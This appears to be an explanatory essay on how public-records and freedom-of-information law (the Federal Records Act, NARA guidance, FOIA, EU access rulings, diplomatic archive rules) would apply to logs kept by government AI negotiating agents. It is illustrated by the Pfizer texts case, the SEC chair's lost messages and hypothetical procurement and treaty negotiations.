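A public agency whose agent negotiates has to keep more records than it would need to settle a dispute with the other side. The dealer's records interest its customers, its regulators and occasionally a court, but an agency's records can interest any voter or taxpayer, and people can usually ask for them without suing or giving a reason. Some files also go to an archive permanently, so that historians can find out what the government did and why.

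### The Federal Records Act

The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* covers recorded information, in any form, that a federal agency makes or receives in connection with public business. The information counts as a record only if the agency has preserved it or should preserve it, as evidence of the agency's decisions and activities or because the information itself is valuable.

Unlike the securities rules, this definition doesn't depend on whether a text is a communication. An agent's instructions, tool results and reasoning traces can all be records, even if no second person reads them. But someone has to judge whether each is worth preserving, and an agency that would rather not keep something can decide that it isn't.

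Agencies may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), so they can't set their own retention periods. The general schedule for procurement files normally requires agencies to keep them for six years after the final payment.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirement for official business conducted using non-official electronic messaging accounts* requires a federal officer or employee who sends a record from an unofficial account to copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. This rule fits agents poorly because an agent is not an officer or employee, and the law defines electronic messages as those used to communicate "between individuals", as the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) points out. If an official let an agent on a personal account bargain with a supplier,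 a court might well treat the official as the sender, but the wording leaves room for argument. The messages could still be federal records, because the general definition of a record is not limited to communication between individuals.

### Does the National Archives' guidance reach agents?

Fischer (2026) sent agencies NARA's current AI guidance on August 21 in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*. The guidance covers existing uses. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common ones: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting them, revising them, and transcribing or summarizing meetings. It doesn't mention agents or exchanges with another organization's software, though NARA may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

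The general tests in the guidance still cover most of a negotiation. NARA asks whether an agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it with others or controlled it. An offer that an agency's AI agent sends to a supplier meets several of these tests. Agencies must also document substantive commitments reached electronically, which include a price agreed between two agents.

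The guidance lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A careless agency could put a whole negotiation in this category and delete the messages once it had signed the contract. That would probably be a mistake, because NARA treats the use of AI as secondary and applies the retention schedule that fits the document. Messages about a purchase would then belong in the procurement file.

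NARA's treatment of audit trails is more worrying. A log of everything employees do in an AI system isn't a record merely because the agency keeps it, though it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. This makes sense for NARA's example of an employee who asks a chatbot some questions for a white paper, changes topic and never uses the answers, but it works badly for an agent that spends public money. Nobody investigates a purchase until something looks wrong, and by then the agency may have deleted the tool results that would explain it. The agency also hasn't necessarily "received" material that stays on an outside AI company's platform, so an agency that rents its agent could argue that the reasoning traces were never its records.

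Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The warning applies even more to AI agents, since an official who asks a chatbot for advice can at least testify later about the decision.

Some states go further. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* treats all AI interactions in the course of an employee's duties as public records, even on a personal account. In North Carolina, retention rules cover prompts as well as outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Washington's law covers writings about government business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained",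 but JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* finds it less certain that the law applies to prompts than to outputs.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to use risk to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep. This would suit negotiating agents better than NARA's approach because an agency could decide, before the first message, that any agent able to commit money needs a full log.

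### A journalist asks for the log

Suppose a federal agency's agent buys 2,000 laptops from a supplier's agent. The agency's system prompt limits the price to $900 each. The agency's agent bids $700, $800, $850 and then $875, which the supplier accepts. A contracting officer approves the deal, worth $1.75 million, and a journalist then requests the complete log under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

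Journalists have already used state records requests to obtain AI logs, though not from negotiating agents. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) describes how Cascade PBS obtained the ChatGPT conversations of city officials in Washington state. The logs showed that employees had used ChatGPT to draft mayoral letters, policy documents and emails to constituents.

FOIA gives people access to what an agency has, subject to nine exemptions. In the laptop purchase, the agency would probably sort the material like this:

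| Material | Likely result | Main argument for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and total price | Release | The supplier may try to protect a detailed price breakdown |
| The agency's messages | Release most | They may repeat the supplier's confidential information |
| The supplier's messages | Release in part | Costs, product plans and other commercial secrets |
| System prompt with the $900 limit | Disputed | Deliberation, and harm to the next purchase |
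| Summary for the contracting officer | Release the facts | The advice in it is deliberation |
| Reasoning traces and tool results | Disputed, if they still exist | Deliberation, and the supplier's secrets |

The exemption for deliberation protects advice and opinions shared within the government before a decision. The bids don't qualify, because they went to an outside company with opposing interests. In *Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat Indian tribes' letters to the Interior Department as internal, since the tribes were pursuing their own claims to scarce water.

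Reasoning traces are harder to classify. Courts protect deliberation mainly so that officials will speak frankly. An agent doesn't become less frank because a journalist might read its trace, so the case for secrecy is weaker. But a trace can repeat what an official wrote in the agent's instructions, and the agency could fairly ask to remove those parts.

The supplier can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since *Argus Leader* (2019), commercial information has generally counted as confidential if the company customarily and actually keeps it private. A separate statute bars agencies from releasing a company's proposal in a competitive procurement unless the contract incorporates it. Agents could make confidentiality claims much more common, since a supplier can easily program its agent to mark every message "confidential". The agency should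 require the supplier to explain which passages would harm it if released, and why.

#### How a released log can give away the agency's limit

The agency most wants to withhold the $900 limit. In *Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court recognized some protection for the government's own commercial information while it awards a contract, but reasoned that the need for protection ends with the award. That reasoning makes sense for a limit used in one purchase, but if the agency uses the same prompt next month, a supplier that knows the limit could hold out for $899. Another 2,000 laptops would then cost $48,000 more than at $875. Agencies must show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest that an exemption protects. The agency could quantify that harm here, but it would still need a court to extend the protection beyond the award.

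Blacking out the prompt wouldn't solve the problem. The bids rose by $100, then $50, then $25. Anyone who noticed that each increase was half the previous one could work out that the bids were approaching $900. Real agents are less regular, but a supplier with fifty released logs could still learn a lot about how the agency's agent makes concessions. A human buyer's old files reveal habits too, but an agency may use the same agent for thousands of purchases.

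The journalist also has a good reason to ask. The log might show that the agent ignored cheaper offers or that someone told it to favor a particular supplier, and withholding everything would hide this from the public. The agency would do better to release the messages after a delay and let its inspector general read the instructions right away. It would also do better to set each limit afresh from current market prices, so that its bargaining doesn't depend on keeping old messages secret.

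A more basic weakness is that FOIA doesn't require an agency to create a log or recover one it no longer has. The journalist can get the reasoning traces only if the agency kept them, either because the Federal Records Act required it or out of caution.

### The Pfizer texts

In 2021, while the European Commission was buying COVID-19 vaccines, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, exchanged texts with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. Matina Stevi, a New York Times journalist, asked for the messages in May 2022. The Commission replied that it held none.

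When an EU institution says it doesn't have the documents someone requested, EU courts presume that this is true. The person asking can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence, and the institution must then give a plausible explanation of why it doesn't have them. In *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission*, which the General Court decided on May 14, 2025, Stevi's evidence included interviews in which Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, described his texts with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. It also included a report by the EU's auditors, who had received no information on the preliminary negotiations for the EU's biggest vaccine contract.

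That was enough to shift the burden to the Commission, which could not meet it. The Commission couldn't tell the judges where the president's staff had looked or whether they had searched her phone. It didn't say whether anyone had deleted the texts, and it only assumed that she had since changed phones. It argued that staff had to register only important messages that were not short-lived. The judges replied that it hadn't explained why these texts were unimportant, and that an institution can't make the right of access meaningless by failing to register its documents. They annulled the refusal.

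The judgment requires institutions to keep documents in a predictable, non-arbitrary way, as far as possible, and to account for a gap once someone has shown that documents existed. It doesn't ban automatic deletion or require institutions to keep every text. An agency whose AI agent negotiated a contract with another agent would find it hard to deny that messages existed, because the contract is itself evidence that the agents exchanged them. The agency's best defense would be a log that records the time of each deletion, the rule applied and the range of messages removed.

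Stevi received an explanation but not the texts. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG*, the Commission searched the president's phone after the judgment and did not find them. It now explained that the president's head of cabinet had judged the texts "short-lived" in summer 2021. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found it plausible that the texts no longer existed, but shared the complainant's concern that the Commission might have failed to keep them after people had asked for them.

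A later case shows why the timing matters. In January 2024, French President Emmanuel Macron sent von der Leyen a message about the EU's trade negotiations with Mercosur, a South American bloc. They used the messaging app Signal with disappearing messages switched on. The Commission registered a request for the message within three days of its arrival, but von der Leyen's office left the request unanswered for 15 months. The Commission also refused to say how soon its messages disappeared, citing security.

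The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, issued in June 2026, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of the request. The Ombudsman could not rule out that the phone had deleted the message after the request came in, and she suggested that the Commission preserve any document as soon as someone asks for it. The Commission replied on August 25 (European Ombudsman, 2026). For agents, preservation could be automatic, with each request stopping the deletion timer before any official reads it.

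### The SEC chair's lost texts

The SEC lost nearly a year of text messages from its chair, Gary Gensler, while it was fining firms for failing to keep messages. Its Office of Inspector General traced the loss to a cleanup rule and a hasty repair.

Gensler's phone stopped reporting to the SEC's device-management system on July 6, 2023, though it otherwise worked normally. On August 10, the technology office began automatically wiping any phone that had not reported for 45 days, assuming nobody was using it. Four internal reports listed Gensler's phone as inactive, and a contractor overlooked an automated warning. On September 6, the system wiped the SEC's applications from the phone.

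This didn't affect the texts, but staff trying to help Gensler then reset the phone to its factory state, which erased them. The last backup was from October 18, 2022. The reset also erased the phone's own logs, and the SEC had failed to collect other logs centrally until mid-July, so nobody could determine why the phone had stopped communicating. Contractors produced a report on the incident for about $53,000, but it dated the start of the problem 17 days too late.

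The SEC recovered some of Gensler's missing texts from the people he had exchanged them with. His staff guessed which 34 people within the agency he texted frequently, and two officials elsewhere in the government supplied screenshots. Of the recovered conversations, about 56 percent concerned logistics, 38 percent concerned the agency's work and 6 percent were personal. One was about when the SEC would sue certain crypto trading platforms. The inspector general concluded that most of the texts still missing were probably federal records too, but no one could establish how many there had been.

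An agency could easily have a similar cleanup rule that deletes the working files of any agent idle for 45 days, including one waiting for a supplier's answer. The rule should first check that the archive has a complete copy, and if the check fails, it should keep the files and alert someone. The agency should also store a list of counterparties and message numbers somewhere else. With such a list, the SEC could have known whom to ask and when it had recovered everything.

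The SEC faced much less pressure under the US system to explain the gap than the Commission faced from the EU court. In a FOIA case, the agency mainly has to show that it made a reasonable search. The inspector general found closed requests for "any communications" in which nobody had searched Gensler's texts. Since the SEC hadn't looked, it never told those requesters that messages were missing. It notified NARA of the loss only in June 2025, almost 22 months after the reset. The EU's approach is better for AI agents' records, because the agency controls the deletion settings and the requester can't see them.

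After the loss, the SEC removed texting from most of its phones. NARA warns that such bans are hard to enforce and can push employees onto personal accounts. An agency that bans AI agents after losing one log could likewise push officials to use their own.

### When both parties are states

There seems to be no publicly documented case of two states negotiating through AI agents, though governments could be trying it in secret. The closest documented problems involve leaders' own messages, such as Macron's. In June 2026 the EU Ombudsman also opened an inquiry into the Commission's refusal to release von der Leyen's chat with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, as RFE/RL's *Омбудсмен ЕС начала дело против фон дер Ляйен из-за чата с Зеленским* reports.

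Suppose that two coastal states use agents to divide a fishing quota. In message 31, the southern state's agent writes that it "can accept 60 percent for the north this season". The final text gives the north 60 percent and doesn't mention a season. A year later, the south wants to renegotiate, but the north considers the split permanent.

Two firms could take a dispute to court and demand each other's files. When the parties are states, no regulator can inspect both, and the International Court of Justice can hear their case only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. The court can ask for documents, but it can do little more than formally note a refusal.

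The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations also makes an embassy's archives "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", so the host country can't search them or order the embassy to hand them over. This protection should also cover an embassy AI agent's log on a rented server, although the drafters were thinking of paper. The protection is less clear after a leak. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed a leaked American cable as evidence, partly because nobody had shown that it came from the embassy's own archive.

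States also often want secrecy for reasons other than hiding misconduct. A government may tentatively offer a concession that it would have to disown if its voters heard of it too early. Diplomats use unsigned papers to make such offers, and a signed log of every message would make the offers impossible to deny. Negotiators may then stop making tentative offers through the agents and go back to unrecorded conversations.

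#### What a joint record could do

Like the adviser and the dealer, the two states could each keep a full copy of the shared messages and exchange signed hashes, so that neither could secretly alter message 31. The words "this season" could matter a great deal, because treaty law allows interpreters to consult preparatory work when a text is ambiguous.

A neutral third party, such as the UN or another government, could hold the hashes without seeing any messages. States already appoint depositaries to keep the original texts of treaties. The US State Department must by law publish a documentary history of American foreign policy, with a target of 30 years after the events. If the two states lodged their hashes now, a historian in 2056 could also use them to check whether a released copy of message 31 was genuine.

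But a joint record couldn't make either state produce anything, accept an interpretation or honor its commitments. It also wouldn't show whether the southern agent had authority to offer 60 percent, or what two ministers had agreed by phone. If the states encrypted the only copy so that opening it required both their keys, they would protect secrecy, but either could block access when the other needed proof. Separate copies avoid this problem, but either state can leak them. The more secretive government's records could also be disclosed under the other's freedom-of-information law, although most such laws have exemptions for foreign relations.

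A joint record might create an obligation that one side didn't intend. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding international agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude one. The minutes listed commitments that the two governments had accepted. Two agents that sign a summary of agreed points after every session could routinely create similar agreements. To prevent this, the states would need to agree in advance that nothing in the log binds them until a named person signs a separate text.
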